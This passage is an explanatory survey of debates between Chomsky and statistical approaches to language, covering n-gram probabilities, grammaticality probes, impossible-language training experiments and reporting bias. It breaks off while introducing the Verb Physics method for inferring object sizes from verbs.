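- **"Ideas green":** "ideas" leads to class A with a probability of 0.05 and to class B with 0.95. Class A produces "green" with a probability of 0.001 and class B with 0.0001. The total is 0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000145.

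"Green ideas" is therefore about 11 times as probable as "ideas green", even if the training text contains neither. The model can estimate both probabilities from what it has learned about "green" and "ideas" in other pairs.

After training on newspaper text, Pereira's model made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. Each string has four steps from one word to the next, and their probabilities multiply, so a 21-fold advantage at each step would give a ratio of 21⁴, or about 194,000.

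The newspapers might have quoted Chomsky's sentence, which was famous by then. To rule this out, Norvig repeated the test with a model trained on Google's collection of books from 1800 to 1954. His model was cruder, with Laplace smoothing and no word classes, but it still made the sentence about 10,000 times as probable as the reversal. It could work without classes because Chomsky was also wrong to assume that parts of the strings had never appeared. Norvig found no sign of either full string in print before 1955, but he says every two-word part had certainly occurred. He adds that a statistical model can give both strings a far lower probability than "Effective green products sell well", while a grammar that only sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical cannot make this distinction.

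The size of the ratio depends heavily on the model and the text. Sprouse and colleagues, who are more sceptical of statistical grammars, accept that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings, but their model of three-word sequences gave a ratio of only about 38. They also asked people to compare every pair of the 120 possible orders of the five words. They collected four judgments on each of the 7,140 pairs and turned the results into ratings with the Elo system used in chess. People rated three orders above Chomsky's sentence, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously". The scores of the three-word model, corrected for word frequency, accounted for about 10% of the variation in people's ratings, and those of a small neural network for about 20%. A model can therefore rank Chomsky's two strings correctly and still predict people's ratings of the other orders poorly.

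### "Never, ever, ever"

Smoothing does not resolve another of Chomsky's objections. Norvig illustrates it with two sentences, slightly shortened here, "I never, ever, ever fiddle around with electrical equipment" and "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment". Swapping "fiddle" and "fiddles" makes both ungrammatical, no matter how many times the speaker says "ever".

A Markov model that predicts each word from the two before it must predict the verb in both sentences from "ever, ever". It therefore gives "fiddle" the same probability after "I" as after "She", and does the same for "fiddles", so whichever form it rates as more probable will be wrong in one of the sentences. A model with a longer window can handle these two sentences, but it fails in the same way once there are enough repetitions to fill the window. More training text does not help, because the subject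 is still outside the window.

Lengthening the window also requires many more probabilities if the model stores a separate one for each context. Norvig calculates that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a model that uses two preceding words needs 10¹⁵ probabilities, and each extra word multiplies this by 100,000. Chomsky objected that a child cannot learn a billion values in a childhood of 100 million seconds, or about three years. Norvig replies that nobody thinks the child learns them one at a time, since smoothing can set many near-zero values at once.

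The "never, ever" argument rules out every Markov model with a fixed window, but because of the window, not the use of probabilities. A model that stores whether the subject takes "fiddle" or "fiddles" can keep that information through any number of repetitions. Norvig points out that even a fairly simple finite-state model can do this.

Other sentences need a model with more structure. A probabilistic context-free grammar builds sentences out of nested phrases and gives a probability to each rule for building them. A rule that combines a plural subject with a plural verb phrase would apply equally to "the keys are on the table" and "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", because the rule concerns the whole subject and not the word next to the verb.

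Norvig also argues that any non-probabilistic model can be seen as a probabilistic one whose only probabilities are 0 and 1, so probabilistic models can express everything that non-probabilistic models can. This is correct, but it only shows that a suitable model exists. It doesn't show whether a learner could find that model from text, or whether such a learner would also learn languages that no human could.

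Most current language models also have a limited window, but it can hold many thousands of words, and they compute probabilities from weights shared by all contexts instead of storing a separate probability for each one. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, describe how researchers test subject-verb agreement in these models with sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A Markov model needs at least four preceding words to connect "are" with "keys", and the experimenter can always add more words between them. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, favoured the correct verb form in all but a few of the cases they show. People produce the correct form in such sentences about 85% of the time.

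### Why probability is not grammaticality

One of Chomsky's 1957 predictions has held up well. He expected that if one ranked strings of the same length by their statistical closeness to English, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be mixed throughout the list. Futrell and Mahowald give an example in which GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

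Facts about the world also affect a sentence's probability. *Probabilistic syntax* (Manning, 2003) lists among Chomsky's objections that "New York" occurs more often in text than "Dayton, Ohio" for reasons unrelated to language. This influence is a nuisance for a linguist who wants to isolate grammar, but a text-only model could not learn about sizes without it.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, express the problem mathematically. A writer starts with a message *m* and puts it into words either grammatically (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* is then a sum over all messages and both values of *g*:

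P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) × P(*g* | *m*) × P(*m*)

If errors are rare and usually small, a grammatical string has roughly the probability of its message. The probability of an ungrammatical string is then roughly that of the message it comes closest to expressing, multiplied by the small chance of the error.

Hu and colleagues use sentences about moons as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message about one moon has a probability of 1 in 100 million, a message about several moons has a probability of 1 in a trillion, and the "s" is dropped from "emerges" 1 time in 1,000. Then "The moon emerges" has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and "The moon emerge" has a probability of 1 in 100 billion. The grammatical "The moons emerge" has a probability of 1 in a trillion, which makes it ten times less probable than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". GPT-2 also gives "The moon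 emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because most writing about the moon is about Earth's, and Earth has only one.

Probability is therefore informative about grammar when two strings have nearly the same message and differ by a single error. Linguists call these minimal pairs. Hu and colleagues tested the idea on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. On the English sets, GPT-2 and Meta's much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. The result was much worse when the researchers pooled all the sentences and ignored the pairing. Even after corrections for length and word frequency, the chance that a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one never exceeded 75%. Guessing would give 50%.

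Evelina Leivada and colleagues, whom Hu and colleagues quote, see the need to compare sentences in pairs as a failure, since people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. They argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. No threshold on raw probability could do this, because grammatical sentences can be of any length and become less probable as they get longer, so some will always be less probable than any given ungrammatical string.

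Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical also has problems. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical". It could represent sentence structure just as well as a model that had seen the word and still be unable to answer. But Leivada and colleagues are right that people make judgments that raw probability cannot reproduce.

Hu and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models rank sentences so poorly when they almost always write grammatical ones. Their equation suggests an explanation. If writers make an error in one sentence out of a thousand, a model that matches their habits will do the same. All the ungrammatical strings together then have a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, even though some of them are more probable than many grammatical sentences.

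Norvig would question whether a sharp line separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, but he found "It quaked her bowels" in actual use. With a grammar that only classes sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, linguists must either count this one as an error or change the rules, and the new rules will often allow many sentences that speakers reject. A probabilistic model can instead assign the use a low probability.

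People's judgments also vary by degrees. When Sprouse and colleagues ordered example sentences from a linguistics journal by average rating, they found no visible break between good and bad. They explain that many linguists attribute this to memory, plausibility and other influences on judgment, not to the grammar. Linguists' yes-or-no labels accounted for 61% of the variation in ratings of the journal sentences, compared with 14% to 18% for the statistical models when their output was also limited to yes or no. The comparison favours the labels, which came from linguists' judgments, and the models were small even for 2018. Still, a two-way distinction accounts for much of the variation in people's ratings.

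### Grammaticality inside the model

Even if the probability of a sentence mixes grammar with other things, the model's activations might keep them apart. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (July 2026), Li and Kim tested this on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights. To build a probe, they averaged a model's activations at the end of many grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted the ungrammatical average from the grammatical one. They then classified each new sentence by its position along the resulting direction.

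Li and Kim fitted the probe on example sentences from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested it on 67 grammatical contrasts from BLiMP, a separate collection of minimal pairs. The probe succeeded on a contrast if it beat probes fitted on shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points. It succeeded on 9 of the 67 contrasts (13.4%) for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, on 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B, the highest result, and on at least 27 for every other model. For the best models, the probe's accuracy on individual sentences was a good deal lower than its success rate on contrasts. In a later experiment on five of the strongest models, successful English probes were right about 67% of the time.

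The probe might have been detecting improbable sentences rather than ungrammatical ones. To check, Li and Kim trained new probes on misleading examples: grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should then have done no better than chance on new sentences. The largest drop in average accuracy for any model was 3.19 percentage points.

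In an experiment close to Chomsky's example, Li and Kim fitted probes on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones, whose verbs do not fit the nouns around them, much as "sleep" does not fit "ideas". Average accuracy fell by only 1.06 points, and about 90% of the probes that had worked on plausible sentences also worked on implausible ones. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes bad grammar from nonsense, the distinction Chomsky's two strings illustrate. As with other probes, this does not show that the models use the information when they write. Li and Kim leave open how a model comes to represent a sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical.

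### What a new sentence demonstrates

A model that produces or correctly ranks a new well-formed sentence has generalised beyond the strings in its training text. Norvig trained his model on books printed before Chomsky published his sentence, so the model cannot have memorised it. Its correct ranking of the sentence is therefore a counterexample to the claim that statistical models must treat all new sentences alike. However, a model can generalise in this way with almost no information about what the sentence means.

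Size comparisons show this. "The trophy is bigger than the suitcase" and "The suitcase is bigger than the trophy" contain the same pairs of neighbouring words except one, where the first has "trophy is" and the second has "suitcase is". Pereira's model would therefore give a higher probability to the sentence whose first noun makes "is" more likely as the next word. It would give both sentences a reasonable probability as English, but the difference would have nothing to do with the sizes of trophies and suitcases.

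A current model can use the whole sentence to calculate its probability, so a difference in probability between the two sentences might reflect something about the objects. But both sentences are grammatical, and by Hu and colleagues' reasoning, the difference then depends on how likely people are to write each message, which is not the same as how likely it is to be true. Because of reporting bias, people may even write the true message less often than the false one.

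In 2000, Pereira proposed a more demanding test, which judges a learner by whether it can determine if a simple sentence follows from a longer text. He observed that a program trained for one task, such as sorting news stories by topic, can do it well without understanding the stories in the ordinary sense, since a competent reader could also answer many different questions about them. A model that passed Pereira's test for size would infer from "she packed the trophy in her suitcase" that the suitcase is bigger than the trophy.

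## Impossible languages: whether a statistical learner learns too much

Norvig's fifth point was about a theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. Many readers took the theorem to show that examples alone can never teach a language, and that children must therefore be born with much of their grammar. By 2023 Chomsky was making nearly the opposite complaint about language models, that they learn too much, including languages no child could acquire.

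### What Gold and Horning proved

In Gold's setting, a language is a set of strings, and a learner receives strings from it one at a time. Every string in the language turns up eventually, but nobody tells the learner which strings are not in the language. After each string the learner guesses a grammar, and it succeeds if it settles on a correct one for good. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

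Languages with a single letter show why. Suppose the candidates are {a}, {a, aa}, {a, aa, aaa} and so on, plus the infinite language of all strings of a's. A teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses {a}, which it must eventually do or it would fail on that language. The teacher then adds "aa" and repeats both strings until the learner guesses {a, aa}, then adds "aaa", and so on forever. The teacher presents every string in the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner that guesses the infinite language early may never correct itself if the true language is {a, aa}, because no string it sees will contradict the guess.

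The standard classes of formal grammar, including context-free grammars, are all large enough for the theorem to apply. Children do learn language, so they must start with some restriction or preference among languages. But this need not be a grammar, since a general preference for simple patterns might be enough. Gold's learner also faces harsher conditions than a child, because it has to find exactly the right language even when the teacher orders the strings to mislead it, which parents don't do.

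In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig recommends a 2004 article by the philosopher Kent Johnson, who also concluded that Gold's theorem is a result about formal languages and doesn't bear on how children acquire language. Norvig accepts that people have some innate capacity for learning language, but he says nobody knows whether that capacity is specific to language.

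James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can get around Gold's result if the grammars are probabilistic. His learner starts with a preference among probabilistic context-free grammars and updates it on strings that the true grammar produces at random. This lets the learner treat a string's absence as evidence. Suppose one candidate grammar never produces "aaa" and another produces it 10% of the time. The chance of seeing no "aaa" in 100 strings from the second grammar is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so a learner that has seen none can all but rule out that grammar. Gold's learner cannot reason this way, because a teacher may be holding "aaa" back.

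Horning's proof assumes unlimited examples and computation, but *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) notes that the usual training method for these grammars can get stuck on a poor grammar, and that Cohen and Smith showed that finding the best one is, in general, a type of problem with no known fast method. So Horning refuted the claim that learning from examples is impossible in principle, but he did not show that a child could do it.

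*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes recent theoretical work on an easier task, in which the learner must produce new strings that belong to a language but need not identify the language. A learner can do this and still never produce large parts of the language, so fluent output is weaker evidence of having learned a language than it may appear.

### The 2023 objection

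In a 2023 New York Times essay on ChatGPT, Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, who works on AI, called such programs "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Quanta Magazine (2025) summarised this part of the essay as the claim that language models are irrelevant to linguistics because they learn too well.

An impossible language is one with rules unlike those of any human language. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, gives the standard example. English turns "The dog will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A child might guess that the rule is to move the third word, but that would turn "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" The real rule depends on how the words group into phrases. Linguists have found rules of this kind everywhere,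 but never a rule that requires speakers to count words.

If people cannot acquire counting rules in the normal way, a theory of human language should explain why. A system that learned them as easily as ordinary rules would not explain why human languages lack them. Futrell and Mahowald compare this reasoning to a complaint about Ptolemy's astronomy, which described the planets' paths with epicycles, circles that travel around other circles. Enough epicycles can trace almost any path, so a good fit to the real paths reveals little about why planets move as they do.

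The opposite result would weaken Chomsky's argument. If a learner with no built-in grammar had trouble with the same languages that people do, an innate grammar would no longer be needed to explain why those languages do not exist.

### Altering English

Chomsky and his co-authors reported no experiment. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran one with twelve altered versions of English. In the examples below, each word counts as one token, the unit of text a model reads, though real tokens are often parts of words.

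| Alteration | "She packs the small trophy carefully" becomes |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle: a new order for every sentence | for example, "trophy she carefully the packs small" |
| Fixed shuffle: one arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | for example, "small carefully she trophy packs the" |
| Local shuffle: the same reordering within each group of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | for example, "the she packs carefully small trophy" |
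| Even-odd shuffle: every other token first, then the rest | "she the trophy packs small carefully" |
| Partial reversal: backwards after a randomly placed marker, R | "she packs R carefully trophy small the" |
| Full reversal, with the same marker | "carefully trophy small the R packs she" |
| Counting: a singular or plural marker, S or P, four words or four tokens after the verb | "she pack the small trophy carefully S" |

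Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on each version, five times with different random starting points. The text came from BabyLM, a collection meant to resemble the amount and kind of language a child encounters. For comparison, they also trained models on normal English, on English with R inserted but nothing reversed, and on English with S or P directly after the verb ("she pack S the small trophy carefully").

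Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Normal English had lower perplexity than any of the shuffled languages throughout training. Random shuffling had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles, where smaller groups gave lower perplexity than larger ones. The reversed languages were much closer in perplexity to their comparison language, and the counting languages differed only slightly from theirs.

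The largest gap, on randomly shuffled sentences, is the least informative, because even a perfect predictor would do worse when the order is random. The other alterations are reversible, so a predictor that had fully mastered the rule would find a whole altered sentence as predictable as the original, and a gap on those languages comes from the learner.

Perplexity averages over every token, but a counting rule affects only the few tokens around each marker, so Kallini and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the markers. The model trained on text with markers next to the verb predicted them best. The counting models also learned to predict them in the right places, but less well, and counting words was harder than counting tokens.

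They also changed activations while the models were running, which probing studies usually don't do. They took activations from a sentence with a plural subject, put them into the same sentence with a singular subject, and checked whether the model switched from S to P. In all three models, information about number started at the subject and moved in the later layers to the last token before the marker. GPT-2 learned the unnatural rule more slowly than the natural one, but with the same kind of mechanism.

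Kallini and colleagues think GPT-2 has a bias toward information locality, meaning that it learns most easily when words that help predict each other are close together. These words are usually close together in human languages, but shuffling moves them apart.

### Was it the right comparison?

Hunter objects to the counting test, the most interesting one because its languages are the least obviously absurd. In the natural version the marker directly follows the verb, and in the unnatural version it comes four words later. The models may simply learn a marker more easily when it is closer to the verb, in which case the result has nothing to do with counting. Linguists claim that people learn a distant connection more easily when it depends on phrases than when it depends on counting.

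Hunter proposes putting the marker right after the verb's object in one language, as in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee", and four words after the verb in the other, as in "He clean the bookshelf with glee S". Both markers are now away from the verb, but only one of the rules involves counting.

Hunter is right about the counting languages, and his point matters more for them than it might for the others, because few people need an experiment to know that a randomly shuffled language is impossible. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), Kallini and Potts, two of the original authors, mention Hunter's pairs among the candidates for new tests.

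Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell ran the 2020 experiment that was the only one Chomsky's side had cited. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), they argue that models learn many impossible languages about as well as real ones. The languages that are hard for models to learn, they say, are just more complex, or random. They count only two in the 2024 study as clearly harder than English. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that every altered language was harder. Both descriptions fit the results, since the differences in difficulty all go in the same direction but several are tiny. The size of the differences matters because people find counting rules more than slightly harder than normal ones, and as far as anyone knows, no community has ever used one.

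In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Evelina Leivada and colleagues criticize the scale on which Kallini and colleagues rank their languages from less to more impossible. They call the order arbitrary because it isn't based on a count of the rules each language breaks or on any other linguistic measure. This weakens the claim that GPT-2's difficulties follow a scale of impossibility, but the comparison of each language with English does not depend on the scale.

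### Other languages

The result might also depend on the choice of English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on translations of the same sentences into 12 languages and on shuffled and reversed versions of each. Eleven of the languages had a lower average perplexity than all their altered versions at every point the researchers checked. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made the text very slightly easier to predict, though the difference could be due to chance.

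The pattern did not hold when they pooled the languages. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. A learner whose difficulties matched the limits of human language should learn every real language more easily than every impossible one, provided other differences between languages do not affect the comparison.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) got a more negative result in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and six alterations of each, which gave 54 comparisons. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of them, about what chance would give. Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder. Full reversal made seven of the nine easier, as did swapping only the first and third words.

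In most of the comparisons the two learning curves were almost identical, so counting which was lower gives tiny differences as much weight as large ones. Swapping two words also leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so it would hardly change an average over all the words. But neither point supports the original claim, because Chomsky predicted nearly identical curves.

Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently from the earlier studies and changed some training settings, and they accept that this may explain the disagreement. They add, plausibly, that a real bias toward human languages should not disappear when such choices change. The evidence that models prefer human languages is strongest when the alternative is heavily shuffled text and weak when it is reversed text.

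Models also show a weak preference for natural languages when the alternatives are closer to the real boundary between possible and impossible languages. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) altered English and Japanese to break common tendencies among the world's languages, such as which word orders usually occur together. Models learned the altered versions more slowly but eventually did about as well on some measures.

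### Larger models, and writing as well as predicting

All of these studies used small models. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained larger ones on the same kinds of altered English. The figures measure how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its comparison language.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights |
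|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Even-odd shuffle | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Partial reversal | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 13% | 1% |

For the largest model, the counting rule was barely harder than the natural one. Jia and colleagues conclude that at larger scales the evidence is closer to Chomsky's view than to Kallini and colleagues' view, and they think large models rely more on meaning and less on grammar.

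A simpler explanation is that Llama and Qwen had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so they may only have had to learn how to convert the altered English. An English speaker who practises reading backwards is in a similar position, and their progress is little evidence of whether a child could acquire backwards English as a first language. Testing Chomsky's claim at this scale would require a large model trained only on the impossible language.

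Prediction may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on altered English. On minimal pairs, the models got only gradually worse at preferring the grammatical sentence as the alterations separated related words. They did much worse at writing, producing far fewer good long sentences. Janarthan and colleagues suggest that impossible languages might not exist because speakers could not pass them on reliably.

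Hunter had already rejected this kind of explanation. On the standard view, he says, a counting language would not arise and then die out, because no child's development would produce one. Janarthan and colleagues' account predicts that a child surrounded by a counting language would pick up much of it but have trouble speaking it, whereas Hunter's predicts that the child would turn it into something else. Nobody can ethically run that experiment, but the commentary *A promise of LLMs* cites smaller ones in which children changed artificial languages to restore common human patterns. According to the commentary, models share the human preference in a weaker form.

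### Do language models refute Chomsky?

In a 2024 chapter titled "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language", the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argues that language models show a learner can acquire a grammar without having one built in. In his view, linguists have therefore lost their main reason for believing that children are born with one.

His best evidence is a record of failed predictions. Futrell and Mahowald recall that as late as 2015, a review by Everaert and colleagues claimed that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone supplied the right structures in advance. Neural models have since learned a good deal about how question words connect to distant gaps in a sentence, though researchers still disagree about how much.

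Futrell and Mahowald don't go as far as Piantadosi. Their 2026 article argues that linguistic theory still gives the best description of what speakers know, and that language models cannot replace it. In their view, researchers can use the models somewhat as they use laboratory animals, to study how a system learns and represents grammar. But they think the models' success shows that a learner can learn a language with soft preferences of mixed origin, some of them useful for tasks other than language. Many linguists had expected learners to need a fixed set of grammatical options.

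In one of the 25 commentaries printed with the article, Johan Bolhuis and colleagues called language models "useless for linguistics" because the models analyse strings of words while the human mind builds nested structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a learner trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as children who learn from sound can represent more than sound. This answers the objection in principle, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model has learned nested structure.

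Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz doubted that the contrast between soft preferences and hard limits means much, since every learner has some fixed set of languages it can learn. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but consider it trivial. Neural networks can represent a huge range of patterns, and their preferences within that range have turned out to matter more than its limits.

Philip Resnik asked readers to imagine aliens who learn to write by reading everything humans have ever written, and asked why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. He mentioned that sharks find prey by sensing electricity and dolphins by sonar. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a shark they could take apart, at least about which parts of the dolphin's method are necessary for catching prey. But the dolphins could not learn from this comparison how they themselves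 hunt, which was Resnik's point.

They also question whether people pass the test that critics set for models. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Hunter answers that adults can solve such puzzles with other mental abilities. The same study partly supports him, because the real and impossible rules engaged different brain regions. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, and most of the experiments on models measure accuracy or something like it.

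### A category error?

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, a 2026 essay, that most of this conflict comes from confusing maturation, learning and evolution. In Chomsky's tradition, a child's grammar matures, much as an organ grows when it has enough food. Learning, in the essay's narrow sense, depends entirely on experience within one lifetime. Evolution works by variation and selection over many generations. They argue that training a language model resembles evolution, so a model's success cannot show that a child learns language from experience.

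They cite an estimate from ChatGPT that a person reading without a break would need about 2,855 years to get through GPT-3's training text. They also deny that models start as blank slates, since engineers choose a network design that favours some patterns over others. They call this design a "digital genome".

The comparison with evolution is loose. Mutations occur whether or not they help the organism, whereas a training algorithm calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error. But their criticism of Piantadosi holds without the comparison. A system that needs as much text as a person could read in thousands of years cannot show that a few years of hearing people talk would be enough to learn a language. Models trained on about as much language as a child hears, such as the BabyLM collection, are better evidence.

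If they are right that training gives a model something like the grammar that evolution gave people, a trained model should learn a new human language from little data and struggle with an impossible one. The results of Jia and colleagues are evidence against this prediction, at least for counting and reversal, although altered English is not really a new language.

### Chomsky's claims after the experiments

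The experiments are most relevant to the 2023 claim that language models cannot distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. The claim is false in that absolute form, because GPT-2 learns several impossible versions of English less well than English even when a perfect predictor would do equally well on both. A weaker version still holds, since what is easy or hard for models to learn does not match the division between human and impossible languages, and for some rules models learn both kinds almost equally well.

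Chomsky's claim that people have an innate grammar is mostly unaffected. Ziv and colleagues correctly say that their negative result is no evidence against it, but the result is little evidence for it either. A model without human limits shows only that this kind of training doesn't produce them by itself. In people, they could still come from memory, the needs of conversation or a genetically specified grammar. Chomsky's view that prediction is different from explanation is also unaffected, because even if a model rejected exactly the right languages, someone would still have to explain why.

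Models provide better evidence about what text contains. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro discuss a Dutch rule that lets speakers shorten "dat is" ("that is") to "das" in some sentences but not others. Linguists had assumed that children hear too little evidence to learn the rule from it. In an informal test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished the two cases and gave a reason based on sentence structure. Its training data may have included linguists' discussions of the rule, so the test proves little. But if a model could do this without those discussions, ordinary text would have to contain the evidence, even if the model is very unlike a child.

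The same reasoning applies to the sizes of objects, where learning too much is not a flaw. People are not born knowing that elephants are bigger than mice, and if mice were bigger, a good learner would learn that instead.

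## Verb Physics: working out sizes from what people do with objects

A text-only model has to learn the sizes of things from what people write, and people almost never write that a house is bigger than a person. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) showed how strong this reporting bias can be. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. Writers mentioned someone's eyes about 390 times as often as someone's spleen. They mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes.

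In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described the main cause of reporting bias. His maxim of quantity holds that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The lecture slides *Bias in Text* (Rudinger, 2017) illustrate the maxim with someone who answers "What are you doing?" with "Breathing, and occasionally blinking". Telling an adult that houses are bigger than people would be just as odd. Gordon and Van Durme note that people also hardly ever say that "bigger" and "smaller" exclude each other. They warned that, at worst, reporting bias might limit how much human knowledge anyone can learn from text.

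Collecting more text does not remove the bias, because the additional writers have the same habits. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found this with models trained on images and their captions. People seldom mention in captions how many objects there are or which is on the left, and larger models trained on more captions did not by default become good at judging either.

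For text-only models the evidence is more mixed. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared real frequencies of human actions with the scores of three language models. The models did better than raw word counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) reported that very large models were starting to overcome the bias when judging the typical colours of objects. They could do this only if the text contained the missing facts in some other form.

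### How a sentence can imply a size

Gordon and Van Durme pointed to one such form. A sentence usually has some news to give and takes other things for granted. "Both my legs hurt" reports a pain, but it also reveals that people normally have two legs. Sizes enter text in the same way, along with several more direct routes:

| Route | Example | What follows about size |
|---|---|---|
| Stated measurement | "The bookcase is 180 cm tall" | An approximate magnitude |
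| Open comparison | "The middle finger is longer than the ring finger" | An order |
| Adjective | "A huge trophy" | Bigger than most trophies |
| Part and whole | "The car's windshield" | The car is bigger than the windshield |
| Containment | "I put my wallet into the pocket" | The pocket is bigger than the wallet |
| Verb | "Tyler entered his house" | The house is bigger than Tyler |

Reporting bias affects the first three routes most. Adjectives can mislead because writers use them for exceptions. "Green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books, and *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers are less likely to mention any colour for objects with one typical colour. A program that counted adjectives might label bananas green, and it could make the same kind of mistake about the size of trophies.

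Containment and verbs are less affected, because a writer who reports an event also implies which object is bigger. Takamura and Tsujii (2015), in *Estimating Numerical Attributes by Bringing Together Fragmentary Clues*, searched Japanese web text for explicit comparisons and for patterns such as "put A in B" and "take A out of B". They collected 6,496 clues about which of two things was bigger, and fewer than 1% were explicit comparisons. They combined these clues with stated measurements and part-whole relations from a thesaurus to estimate a size for each object. The estimates put about 70% to 80% of test pairs in the right order. Some of the sizes were plausible, such as 34 cm for a hand towel and 431 m for an airport, but the estimate for a windshield was only 46 cm.

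Word order may also indicate relative size. Kamath and colleagues note that people tend to say where the smaller, more movable thing is relative to the larger one, so "a poster above a bed" is more natural than "a bed under a poster".

### The design of Verb Physics

In *VERB PHYSICS*, Forbes and Choi (2017) built a system that infers the relative sizes of objects from the verbs that connect them. It combined counts with the fact that many verbs are normally used of things in a certain order of size. "The person threw the basketball" would be evidence that people are bigger than basketballs if the system already had the size order that "threw" implies, or evidence of that order if it already had the sizes. The system starts with neither, so Forbes and Choi inferred both together.

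They covered five quantities: size, weight, strength (how durable a thing is), rigidness and speed. For each quantity, the system has two kinds of variable:

- **Object pairs.** One variable stands for the relation between two particular things, such as a person and a basketball.
- **Verb frames.** A frame is a verb with open slots, such as "x threw y" or "x threw y into z". One variable stands for the relation that the frame implies between two of its slots, whatever fills them.

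Each variable can be "bigger", "smaller" or "about equal" (or "heavier", "lighter" and so on). The system gives each value a probability because the implications have exceptions. People usually throw things smaller than themselves, but a javelin is longer than most people who throw one.

Forbes and Choi chose 100 common action verbs, which produced 813 frames. They searched a large collection of sentence fragments for physical objects that appeared together in these frames more often than by chance, and found 3,656 pairs. Crowd workers judged every frame and every pair on all five quantities. Forbes and Choi dropped a frame or pair for a given quantity if fewer than two thirds of the workers agreed or if most saw no general relation. This left 615 frames and 2,552 pairs for size.

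The variables form a network, with links between those that should have related values. The most important links connect an object pair to a frame when the pair appears in that frame in the text. Others connect similar verbs, such as "threw" and "hurled", different frames of one verb, and pairs with similar objects, so that conclusions about a basketball also affect those about a football. Links also connect quantities that usually go together. "x threw y" implies that x is both bigger and heavier than y, so evidence about size can help the system infer weight. But it also implies that x is slower than y, so linking size to speed would introduce errors.

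### "Person threw basketball" in the network

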